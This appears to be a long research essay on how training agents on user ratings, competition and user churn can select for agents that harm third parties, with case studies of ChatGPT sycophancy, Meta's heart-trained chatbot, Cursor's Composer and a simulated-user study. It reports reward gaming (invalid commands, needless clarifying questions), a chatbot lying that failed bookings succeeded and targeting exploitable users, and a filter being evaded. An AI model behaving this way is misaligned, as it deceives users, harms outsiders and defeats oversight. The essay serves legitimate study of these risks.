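Each of these stories became public because somebody unusually well placed chose to tell it. Bird works in the AI industry and Robb reviews gadgets. Anthropic reported the false tip itself; otherwise the police might never have connected an entry in a spam folder with an AI company. Shambaugh called himself "a uniquely well-prepared first target" and wrote that the "next thousand people won't be ready". He recognised at once that his attacker was software, had already removed his personal details from data brokers, and had time to write a long reply the same day.

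News coverage leaves out people who had no reason or no means to come forward. A user who is pleased with an improper favour has good reason to keep quiet, and a stranger displaced by it usually doesn't know there is anything to report. It therefore probably overrepresents users with regrets relative to satisfied ones, which would make users look more scrupulous than they are.

Reporters also favour dramatic cases. Axios noted that the gym story came out amid a run of far more ominous disclosures about AI, which presumably made editors more willing to print it. Engadget's writer suspected that some stories of this kind have "the feeling of a marketing stunt", since an agent that goes too far at least appears to work. Neither outlet would probably report that an agent had quietly taken the last table at a restaurant, even if such cases were far more common.

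The cases are good evidence that users and outsiders can react very differently, and that outsiders often don't know enough to react at all. But the cases are nearly useless for estimating what share of users would approve of a given act.

### An experiment that would compare them

Showing identical transcripts to people in different positions would give a better estimate. No published study seems to have done this with AI agents. The closest is the study that varied the roles of human and AI, but its participants always judged as outside observers.

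Researchers could pay participants a small bonus for getting a place in a session with limited room, and randomly assign each person to one of three roles.

| Role | What the person stands to gain or lose | Counterpart in real life |
|---|---|---|
| User | Gains the bonus if the agent secures the place | Bird |
| Outsider | Loses the bonus if the agent takes the place | The stranger on the waitlist |
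| Bystander | Receives the same pay whatever happens | A paid annotator |

All participants would read the same transcripts. In some, the agent would cancel another person's reservation and say so. In others, it would report that the session was full and offer to watch for an opening. They would rate each transcript and choose between pairs of transcripts, because reward models usually learn from such choices.

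The study would not need to be very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.3² ≈ 174

people. Recruiting 180 per group, or 540 in total, leaves a little room for unusable answers. A difference of 0.3 means that a random person from the more favourable group would give the higher rating about 58 times in 100. That is close to the effect Cheng and colleagues found when an AI took people's side in their real quarrels. If the researchers applied a stricter threshold because they were making three comparisons, they would need about 233 people per group.

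Comparing users with bystanders would show how much personal gain softens people's judgement, and comparing outsiders with bystanders would show how much personal loss hardens it. If bystanders agreed with outsiders, neutral raters could stand in for the people an agent harms. If they agreed with users, even a neutral panel would miss what outsiders object to.

Bystanders might be stricter than users only because they are less involved. Banks describes research in which people judged violations more severely when these were remote from their own lives. A fourth group, whose members have an agent acting for them but receive fixed pay instead of a bonus, could help rule this out. If they were as strict as the bystanders, ordinary users' leniency would have to come from the bonus.

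Researchers can't assign enthusiasm at random, but they could recruit heavy users of agents and other people separately, then assign roles at random within each group. Testing whether a role affects enthusiasts differently takes many more participants than testing the role's effect alone. Detecting a difference of 0.3 in effect size would require about 350 people for each combination of role and experience, or roughly 2,100 for the three main roles. This may be one reason no such study exists yet.

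Even the full version would be unrealistic, because the outsiders would know that an agent had taken their place and whose agent it was, and someone would ask for their opinion. The results would show what the stranger on Bird's waitlist might have said if someone had told them about the agent and asked what they thought.

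## How could ratings from users alone select for overeager agents?

If only users rate agents, other people harmed by an agent can't lower its score. An agent that crosses boundaries will beat a cautious one whenever its users are more satisfied on average, however much it harms everyone else. User approval can select for such agents through training, customers switching products, or dissatisfied users leaving, and any one of these is enough. The theory's weakness is that it depends on how users would rate an agent that stops at the limit and explains why, which no published study seems to have measured.

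### How a stranger's loss drops out of the score

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the chance that a rater prefers a response that crosses a boundary (C) to one that stops (S) depends only on the gap between their scores, r(C) − r(S). As Lambert explains, training fits the scores to raters' choices by minimising the average of −log P, where P is the predicted chance of the choice the rater made. With enough data, the gap approaches the log odds that raters choose C over S. Something can therefore affect the scores only if it affects raters' choices.

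Suppose that crossing benefits the user by b and costs a stranger c, measured on the same scale, and that the user gives the stranger's cost a weight a between zero and one. The learned gap is then

r(C) − r(S) = b − ac

whereas a gap that counted both people equally would be b − c. The stranger's cost vanishes if the user doesn't care about it, and also if the user never sees it. To take invented numbers, let b be 1 and c be 3. Users who saw nothing would prefer the crossing 73% of the time. Users who saw the cost and gave it a tenth of the weight of their own interests would still prefer it 67% of the time. Counting both people equally would bring the figure down to 12%.

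Economists call a harm like this an externality. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, say that an AI system creates one when it affects others without their agreement and the beneficiary doesn't compensate them. They distinguish direct alignment, where a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, where it takes into account everyone it affects. Curran's remark that the gym agent was "perfectly aligned to" Bird is about direct alignment. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that efforts to align models with human values have also centred on the provider and the user rather than on third parties.

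Pooling many people's ratings still leaves out outsiders who gave none. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a reward model trained on an unrepresentative group implicitly combines preferences by a rule that need not match society's. That rule gives zero weight to an outsider who supplies no ratings. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) treat rating a model and being affected by it as separate roles. Each person has their own Bradley-Terry preferences, and the deployed model's decisions determine each person's welfare, whether or not that person rated anything.

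Some externalities are acceptable, though. An agent that fairly books the last place in a class leaves somebody else without one, and Korinek and Balwit note that society permits much competition that hurts rivals. Outsiders' complaints would be an imperfect measure of boundary crossing, because people may also complain when they lose fairly.

Strongly optimising a score can reduce whatever the score leaves out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled a machine whose objective covers only some of the things people care about. Everything in the model draws on shared resources, so giving up a little of an omitted thing always frees resources for a rewarded one. They proved that if the optimisation converges, every omitted thing ends up at its lowest possible level. They were considering things that one person failed to specify, but the proof also holds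 if the omitted interests belong to somebody else.

The assumption about shared resources holds for a full gym class, where giving one person a place means taking it from someone else, but not for most of an agent's work, where harming a stranger would gain the user nothing. The theory therefore predicts overeager behavior mainly on blocked tasks, which the agent can't complete within the rules.

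### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. On blocked tasks, a cautious agent reports that it could not finish, and users approve 30% of the time. A boundary-crossing agent goes ahead. In 90% of cases the crossing works, and users approve 80% of the time. In the other 10% it backfires on the user, who notices, and approval falls to 5%. The overall approval rate is

0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.725

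or 72.5%, more than twice the cautious agent's.

If the crossing backfires in a share x of cases, the two agents tie when 0.80 − 0.75x = 0.30, so x = 2/3. Users alone would favour the cautious agent only if they noticed backfires in more than two thirds of cases. Few people would keep using an agent that unreliable, so on these numbers users' self-interest would do very little to restrain a competent agent.

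Now suppose that half of the crossings harm an outsider, who scores the agent 0 when harmed and 1 otherwise. Outsiders then give the boundary-crossing agent 0.5 on average and the cautious agent 1. If their scores carry a share w of the total weight, caution wins when

0.30(1 − w) + w > 0.725(1 − w) + 0.5w

which requires w to be more than 0.425/0.925, or about 46%. Counting one outsider equally with each user would be just enough. Giving outsiders a tenth of the weight would leave the boundary-crossing agent far ahead, by about 0.70 to 0.37.

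These thresholds depend heavily on the cautious agent's 30%. An agent that offers to watch for a cancellation or suggests another class might do much better than one that gives up.

| Users' approval of the cautious agent | Noticed backfires needed for caution to win | Weight on outsiders needed for caution to win |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 67% | 46% |
| 50% | 40% | 31% |
| 70% | 13% | 5% |

Users might also object on the outsider's behalf. Suppose they learned of every harmed outsider and approved of those crossings only 5% of the time, as though the harm had been their own. Approval of the boundary-crossing agent would fall to about 39%, which is still higher than a cautious agent's approval if that is 30%, but lower if it is 50%. So even scrupulous users might reward overreach if the alternative is an agent that doesn't help, and developers could do a lot of good by making cautious agents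 more useful.

### Training on ratings

A developer could turn these approvals into training data by pairing the two agents' responses and keeping the pairs where users approved one and rejected the other. The boundary-crossing response would be the approved one in 86% of those pairs, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.8.

Training then amplifies the gap. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, fully optimized training multiplies the odds of crossing by e^(gap/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model starts by crossing boundaries on 10% of blocked tasks. With the same raters and the same opinions, that share rises to about 40% if β is 1 and about 80% if β is 0.5.

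This can happen even if nobody wants the harm. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Another model played an audience of 20 personas, who compared pairs of messages, and El and Zou trained the model on the message that the majority preferred in each pair. In one version, the model also learned to predict the audience's reasons.

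In that version, one of the models, Qwen, had a win rate against its untrained self on social media about 7.5 percentage points above 50%. The share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful, but misleading or harmful content increased in 18 of the 20 combinations of model, training method and type of harm they tested. Both exceptions involved the other model, Llama, whose social media disinformation fell.

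The experiment supports the mechanism better than it supports any forecast about agents, because the models only wrote messages, many of the increases were small in absolute terms, and the audience was artificial. When El and Zou tested one of the trained models on people, its sales pitches won 56% of 925 comparisons, so at least the commercial gain wasn't confined to the simulation. Much of the harm also fell on the audience itself, when customers chose a misleading pitch without realising it, which is closer to harm that users don't notice than to harm done to a stranger.

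Harm from a crossing can stop ratings from rewarding it, but only if the raters learn about the harm. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves that when raters see only part of what a system did, training can favour behaviour that makes the result look better than it was. Training on ratings like Bird's could therefore make crossings more common and agents less candid about them.

Developers can also break it by adding their own penalty for crossings. In the example, subtracting more than 1.8 from the score of every crossing would reverse the preference. But a developer has to detect a crossing to penalise it. If an automatic check caught only half of them, the penalty would have to be twice as large, and training would favour the kinds of crossing the check missed.

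### Customers who switch products

Competition can select for overeager agents even if no developer trains on ratings. Suppose the two agents in the example are rival products, each with half the market, and every user who disapproves of a result moves to the other product before the next blocked task. After each blocked task, the cautious product loses 70% of its users and the boundary-crossing product loses 27.5%. Their shares stop changing when equal numbers of users switch in each direction, which happens when the boundary-crossing product has about 72% of users. Real customers would move much more slowly, because most tasks aren't blocked and switching takes effort.

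Researchers have made a reasonable case that competition improves alignment specifically with the customer. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) shows that a market of imperfect providers can serve a user well if some weighted mix of the providers' aims is close to the user's. This happens, for example, when every developer tries to build an aligned model and each makes different random mistakes. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the idea to many users with different aims. If providers can tailor their models to each user, under a similar condition every user does as well as they would with a fully aligned model.

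That is good for Bird but possibly bad for the stranger. A market that gives every user an agent fully devoted to that user's aims has solved direct alignment, but the agents may still take places from each other's users and from people who have no agent. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes a game in which people first choose their agents' preferences and the agents then bargain with each other. Because people can choose almost any preferences, the game may become a race to the bottom that destroys some of what the agents are bargaining over.

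Prices also limit some misbehavior by AI agents, but probably not this kind. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents divert computing capacity from useful work to a task that only raises the agent's score. As diversion spreads, useful AI work becomes scarcer, firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Each remaining unit of useful work then earns more profit. Since the agents in the model also value profit, they divert less.

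This restrains an agent that wastes its owner's resources, but an overeager agent crosses boundaries to get its owner more of what the owner wants. Overreach fits better with the other half of Pinter's model, in which diversion raises the chance of a loss that hits all firms, but each firm takes that chance as given because its own contribution is tiny. Similarly, one person whose agent jumps a waitlist hardly affects whether waitlists keep working, but thousands of such people would.

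Customers would instead switch to agents that respect boundaries if crossings often hurt them, or if they feared being held responsible for what their agent did. A developer can enforce a rule against overreach when training its own model, but it can't stop customers from moving to a competitor that allows overreach. A binding industry-wide rule would solve that problem.

### Users who leave

Dissatisfied users may also give up on agents altogether, which changes who is left to provide feedback. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled this for any system that developers repeatedly retrain on its users' data. For each group k, the expected number of users in the next round is

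λₖ(t + 1) = λₖ(t) × ν(Rₖ) + bₖ

where λₖ(t) is the group's current size, Rₖ is how badly the system serves it on average, and bₖ is the number of newcomers. The function ν gives the share of users who stay, which falls as R rises. A group's weight in the next round of training is its share of all users:

αₖ = λₖ / (sum of λ over all groups)

A badly served group therefore shrinks, its losses count for less in the next version, and it may then be served even worse.

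If a group gains b users each round and keeps a constant fraction ν of its existing users, it settles at b / (1 − ν) users. In an invented example, 100 careful users and 100 enthusiasts start using an agent each round. If 70% of careful users and 90% of enthusiasts stay each round, the groups settle at about 333 and 1,000, so careful users supply a quarter of the ratings. If the developer then retrains the agent to suit the majority, and retention changes to 50% and 95%, the groups settle at 200 and 2,000. Careful users then supply 9% of the ratings, even though they are still half of all newcomers.

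Even groups that start out equal can become unequal. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups of the same size that a system initially served about equally well. Random differences in accuracy gradually favoured one group, and after 500 rounds there was almost no data from the other. They also proved that a fair balance can be unstable when serving one group better makes the system worse for the other. For example, suppose an agent has a setting for how boldly it acts, and half of its users want each extreme. The midpoint is fair, but a small surplus of users on one side moves the setting towards them, which drives away more users on the other side. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) gives further conditions under which the gap between groups widens every round.

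In the model, the users who leave need not be the careful ones. If most of an agent's first customers were cautious, the people who wanted bold agents would leave. Overreach becomes more likely if enthusiasts arrive first and like bold agents, but there is little evidence that enthusiasts do like them. When users notice harm, their ratings help protect against overreach, but departures can weaken this protection because harmed users may stop rating the agent.

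Developers can counter this by giving extra weight to whichever users the system serves worst, as Hashimoto and colleagues propose. They tested this on text autocompletion using feedback from 1,000 paid online workers, each assigned messages in either African-American or standard American English. In the African-American English group, median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of five, and the share willing to continue rose from 70% to 85%. The workers only said whether they would continue, and the researchers simulated the later rounds, so the test isn't direct evidence of users leaving a real product.

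The remedy can't help someone who was never a user. In the retention formula, the stranger on Bird's waitlist belongs to a group with no current users and no new ones, so the group's weight is zero in every round. Hashimoto and colleagues say that no algorithm can protect a group that rarely appears in the data.

### Whether reputation protects outsiders

Companies lose business when they get a bad name, but it depends on whom they have harmed. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) studied penalties announced in Britain between 2001 and 2011. Regulators then announced each case only once, when it ended, and included any fine in the announcement. The researchers could therefore treat any fall in a firm's share price beyond the payment itself as damage to its reputation.

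On average, the reputational loss was almost nine times the fine. But it came entirely from misconduct that harmed customers or investors. When the victims were third parties who didn't trade with the firm, such as people harmed by money laundering, the announcement had no effect on the share price.

Studies of pollution, which typically harms people who aren't the firm's customers, found much the same thing. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that American firms' losses in market value were about as large as their legal penalties, so little of the loss could have come from damage to their reputations. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) confirmed this result and found no significant reputational penalty on average in newer data.

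This is the best evidence that the market wouldn't correct the problem on its own. A developer should expect to lose customers if its agent erases their databases, but very few if its agent displaces strangers. AI companies may be somewhat different from banks and polluters, because a business that reads about an agent breaking into someone else's system may reasonably worry about its own. That worry would help with dramatic break-ins, but much less with agents displacing people on waitlists.

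### What liability would change

Liability could give users or developers a reason to care about harm to the stranger. If Bird had to compensate the person he displaced, he would have a selfish reason to rate the agent lower, and his rating would begin to reflect the harm. If Anthropic had to pay, it would have a reason to overrule his rating. Armour and colleagues concluded in a VoxEU column that regulators should impose much greater penalties for wrongs against third parties, because wrongdoers don't suffer reputational losses for them.

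*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a standard principle from the economics of accidents: the party that can reduce the expected harm most cheaply should be liable. For the gym booking, that was arguably the developer, since few users would think to forbid an agent from cancelling a stranger's reservation. But users need to bear some liability too, or they will have no reason to supervise. *How to Count AIs* (2026) cites a similar economic argument for holding people liable for wrongs committed by those who act on their behalf. Contracts can't replace this liability, because they divide losses between the companies that provide and deploy an agent and leave out the person harmed.

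The law on liability for rogue AI agents is unsettled. Stanciuc (2026) reported in October in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House preferred lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe, while experts doubted that American law covered rogue agents. Rossini (2026) wrote in December in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that essential gaps remained, especially for model developers. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan Senate push to make the makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable for misuse of the models.

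Even a clear law would do little to prevent small harms that nobody traces to an agent. If only one displaced person in 100 found out what had happened and claimed compensation, each payment would have to be 100 times the harm to give users and developers the right incentive.

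## What happened when developers trained on user feedback?

Developers who train a model on user feedback reliably get more of the reactions they train for, but in the best-documented cases the model also learned a habit they didn't want. ChatGPT flattered people, a Meta chatbot said goodbye too often, and Cursor's coding agent asked questions to avoid making edits. The Cursor case counts against the idea that feedback always makes agents bolder. The developers in these cases didn't test whether an agent learns to cross boundaries at a stranger's expense.

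### Thumbs ratings in ChatGPT

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the chatbot began praising almost anything. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that it told a user who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea "has potential". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes worse behaviour, including fuelling people's anger and urging them to act on impulse.

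OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

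An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, and each of two new signals scores the flattering answer two points higher. If only one new signal is added, with 20% of the total weight, the frank answer still wins by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points, so a developer who tested each signal separately would see no problem. If the two new signals each get 20%, the primary signal's weight falls to 60% and the flattering answer wins by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points.

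Thumbs ratings probably weren't the only cause. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, but it described thumbs ratings as an ordinary part of how it trains models. An OpenAI model designer, quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, said the update had also launched with a system message (the standing instructions given to a model) that had unintended effects. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the previous version, from March, was already too flattering.

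Another kind of user feedback may explain some of the earlier flattery. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed users two responses and recorded which they preferred. *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, ziyunli's excerpt of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that OpenAI staff called training on these choices "local user preference optimization". Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on user signals scored little better on internal tests of science or reasoning. Engineers kept using the signals because people liked the model, though some staff warned that overusing them could make it unsafe.

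*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) offers theoretical support for OpenAI's explanation. It describes how flaws in human feedback can train models to favour agreement over factual correctness.

### Why OpenAI released the update anyway

OpenAI tested several candidates for the April update on a small share of users. One, known internally as HH, did best. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off and was too eager to validate people.

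OpenAI says it had to weigh good test results against a few subjective doubts. None of its pre-release checks tested for sycophancy, and some expert testers were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI chose to launch "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", a decision it later called wrong.

User feedback therefore served as a reward in training HH and then as a reason to release it. The live test was a poor check on the reward because both measured nearly the same thing in largely the same group of users. Users who press thumbs up on flattering answers will probably also prefer the model that gives more of them.

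OpenAI's most vocal users hated the update immediately. They may have different tastes from most people, or flattery may become irritating after many answers even if it is pleasant at first. Their complaints were also user feedback, so feedback helped expose the problem as well as cause it. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the Sunday night after the launch and began restoring the March version the next day.

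OpenAI has since said it would block launches over behaviour problems even when user tests looked good, and add tests for sycophancy. These changes give some protection against misleading ratings. Its promise to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction is less reassuring, because HH had also increased daily return visits. OpenAI also planned early trials for users who wanted to give direct feedback, but these volunteers are likely to include many enthusiasts.

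Commercial pressure also continued. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating, and some users found it cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a target of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Tangermann reports in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* that in December Altman called for "better use of user signals" and for the top place on Arena's leaderboard.

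OpenAI has since let users choose how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds (Fortune, 2026). This is a sensible way to handle differences in taste that affect only the user. A similar setting for how boldly an agent acts would be much less suitable, because the user would be choosing how much risk other people bear.

Thumbs ratings came from users, so they could not register harm to outsiders. If ChatGPT encouraged a user to act on their anger, the person they were angry with could not rate the answer. Users could at least see the flattery in the answers, whereas many boundary crossings are not visible there.

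### Heart reactions at Meta

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta built a reward from the hearts that people can add to the Meta AI chatbot's responses, and they reported the side effects. They chose hearts partly because they were associated with continued use. When the share of hearts in a new user's first-day feedback was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher.

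But only about 0.1% of responses get a heart, mostly in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a response would get one. They raised the share of examples with hearts to 10% and labeled every response without a heart as zero, including those that users liked but didn't react to.

They then trained versions of a Llama model on three rewards: helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. The model generated four responses to each request, and training used the best-scoring one. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on hearts varied. They tested each version on at least a million requests from Meta AI's users.

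| | No weight on hearts | Moderate weight | Heavy weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts received | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise is real but small in absolute terms, from 1,000 responses per million receiving hearts to about 1,280. The estimate for the moderate version is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 19%. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The most visible change in the model was a more cheerful tone.

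The goodbyes arose because people often add a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, which made responses containing "bye" twice as likely as average to receive one. The heavily trained version turned this fairly weak association into a habit of ending conversations unnecessarily, and sometimes said goodbye on every turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Nobody at Meta wanted these changes, and presumably few users did.

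The reward model's treatment of refusals is more relevant to boundary crossing. Users rarely add hearts when a chatbot turns them down, so the model sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals. Han and colleagues tried to filter such examples out of the training data, which helped only slightly. They relied on the separate safety reward to compensate, but safety scores still fell in both versions trained on hearts.

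This result comes from a real product and is some evidence that ratings could count against an agent that declines to break into a waitlist, since that is also a refusal. The evidence is not strong, because nearly all good answers go without a heart, and a missing heart doesn't mean disapproval. A plain refusal in a chat also gives the user less than a refusal from an agent that suggests an alternative.

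The fix was to try several weights and keep the weight on hearts low. Han and colleagues also suggested counting predicted hearts only when a response already scored well on helpfulness. The same idea could work for boundaries if user approval counted only after an agent passed a check on what it did to other people.

Hearts could not show whether a response harmed someone other than the user. The safety reward could have detected some kinds of harm to others, because it was trained on expert annotators' judgments of whether responses were harmful. It was also calculated separately and given a fixed weight, so users' enthusiasm could not change what counted as unsafe. But Han and colleagues also proposed using predicted hearts, alongside other checks, to block releases that would please users less. A more cautious model might fail that test simply because it refused more often.

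### Cursor's agent learned to ask questions

Cursor's Composer model is a coding agent that edits users' files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training process that is closer to a continuous feedback loop than any of the other cases here. Cursor releases a version of Composer, records how users respond and converts their responses into rewards. It then adjusts the model, tests whether it has become worse, and releases the new version if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, so users can receive several versions in a day.

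Cursor tested the method on live users with Composer 1.5 and saw modest gains. The agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the wait for a response fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't report whether the agent exceeded its instructions more or less often.

Cursor describes two ways Composer learned to exploit the reward. In one case, Cursor at first discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

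The second exploit is more surprising if user feedback is supposed to produce overeager agents. Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, so it could be penalised for a bad edit but not for code it hadn't written. It learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit looked risky. Cursor wanted the agent to ask when a request was ambiguous, but the reward never penalised further questions, and without a correction the share of responses containing edits would have fallen sharply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate.

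Cursor hasn't published the formula, but an invented one shows how the incentive works. Suppose an edit earns 1 point if the user keeps it and loses 3 if the user rejects it, while a question always scores 0. If p is the chance that the user keeps the edit, editing has an expected score of

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

which is above zero only when p is more than 75%. On a difficult task where every edit has a 60% chance of success, the agent would ask questions indefinitely. If the developer then charges 1 point for each question, the agent should edit whenever p is more than 50%. With a charge of 2 points, it should edit whenever p is more than 25%, which most people would call reckless.

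In this example, the agent goes from timid to reckless even though users' opinions stay the same. The developer decides how bold the agent is by setting the penalty for asking a question, perhaps without thinking of this as a decision about boundaries. Cursor had a good reason to intervene, since a coding agent that won't edit code is of little use. But its correction pushed the agent towards more action, so a developer's fix can also make an agent overeager.

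The case weakens the hypothesis in one important respect, because it shows that users' reactions can discourage an agent from taking chances with their own work. Composer could learn to avoid risky edits only because bad edits lowered its reward. But it learned to ask questions because they carried no penalty, so the case doesn't show that users preferred them. The risk was also mainly that a user would reject the edit, which is different from the risk that a stranger would lose something.

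Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder, because people trying to get work done will notice it, and each failed trick then works like a bug report. This is a good argument about tricks that users notice, such as broken commands and endless questions. But if an agent finished a job by using a colleague's password without permission, the user would probably see nothing to complain about and keep the edit, so the trick would raise the reward without being reported.

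Cursor's signals might register harm to other people if a colleague found a harmful edit and deleted it, since the edit would then no longer persist in the code. But Composer currently gets feedback within about an hour of suggesting an edit, so many colleagues would act too late to affect the score. People outside the company, such as customers whose data the new code exposed, would have even less chance of affecting it.

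Cursor expects that as agents work alone for longer, users will give feedback less often and will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. Jackson and colleagues think this feedback will be clearer. It may well be clearer about the result, but it would contain less information about how the agent produced it.

Real-time training is also only part of how Cursor shapes its agents. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the next model learned mainly from simulated coding tasks, with extra rewards for qualities such as communication and coding style. Cursor also tests for "eager editing" by checking whether the model leaves code alone when a user has only asked a question, though this boundary is the user's own.

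### Simulated users who reward bad behaviour

The most worrying results come from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which used language models in place of real users. These simulated users rated a chatbot's messages from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They trained the chatbot on these examples, collected new conversations and repeated the process. The chatbot was a small Llama model that already had safety training.

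One of their four settings resembles the gym case. A user asks the chatbot to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Simulated users tended to give low ratings when the chatbot admitted the error. After training, the chatbot often lied and said the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip, or carried on as if it had never tried to book.

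This is decent evidence about what an agent learns when users give it bad ratings for admitting that a task is blocked and can't check its claims. The chatbot didn't take anyone else's booking, but it had no way to in this setup. An agent with more options might have lied, broken a rule or done both.

In another setting, users described a temptation and wanted the chatbot to encourage them. Williams and colleagues made only some of these users "gameable", meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. Even when just 2% were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their profiles and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

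A small minority of gameable users is enough if the model can treat them differently. Suppose they make up 2% of users, and harmful advice scores 1 point more than good advice with them and 1 point less with anyone else. Giving harmful advice to everybody would change the average score by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, so training would discourage it. Giving it only to gameable users would raise the average by 0.02 without lowering anyone else's scores, so training can still reinforce it.

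The chatbot also learned to identify gameable users by a cue unrelated to weakness. In one variation, the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. When the two groups looked identical at first, the chatbot learned to tell them apart during the conversation, though less accurately, behaving harmfully with 75% of gameable users and 20% of the others.

If the same happened with agents, an enthusiastic minority might influence the model even when outnumbered. The model could learn to jump queues only for users who seem likely to approve. The average user would have a well-behaved agent and no reason to complain, while strangers would still lose their places. No published experiment appears to have tested this, but the possibility is a good reason not to rely on average behaviour across all users.

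Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often didn't detect the problem either, because the trained models scored no worse on them. When only 2% of users were gameable, any difference in scores disappeared. When Williams and colleagues had models write out their reasoning first, the models almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so reading an agent's reasoning might also be falsely reassuring.

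### Repairs that backfired

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data, which did little to reduce the harmful behaviour even when those examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the model's scores on public tests, so a developer could easily have concluded that the remedy worked.

The other remedy was a separate "veto" model that read each conversation and removed harmful ones before training. It often helped, but no version worked reliably in every setting. In the booking setting, the veto model stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking instead. The veto model missed much of the subtler behaviour, even though it had access to the hidden errors and its instructions listed hiding them as an example of deception.

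The chatbot found another way to avoid admitting failure, because admitting it still earned a bad rating. Similarly, a filter that catches cancelled reservations may teach an agent to find a less obvious way into a full class.

Some of the conversations also involved harm to people other than the user. In one, a pharmacist with a gambling habit was considering stealing medication from work to sell. The trained chatbot praised the plan and gave advice on avoiding discovery. The plan could have harmed the pharmacy and its patients, but the rating reflected only how pleased the simulated pharmacist was. The veto model was the only part of the setup that could have accounted for this harm, and it worked only by keeping conversations out of training.

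The experiment shows what can happen but not how often it would. The booking tool always failed, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the simulated reactions were unrealistic. They found similar results with larger models of up to 27 billion parameters, which are still small by current standards. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on people's judgements led models to mislead those people on factual and coding questions. Their findings make it harder to dismiss the results as a quirk of simulated users.

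### Personal agents that train on replies

Newer work has extended these methods to agents. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can train a personal agent while someone is using it. The agent learns from whatever follows each action, including the user's next message, a tool's output or a change on the screen. Repeated requests, corrections and explicit feedback all become training signals.

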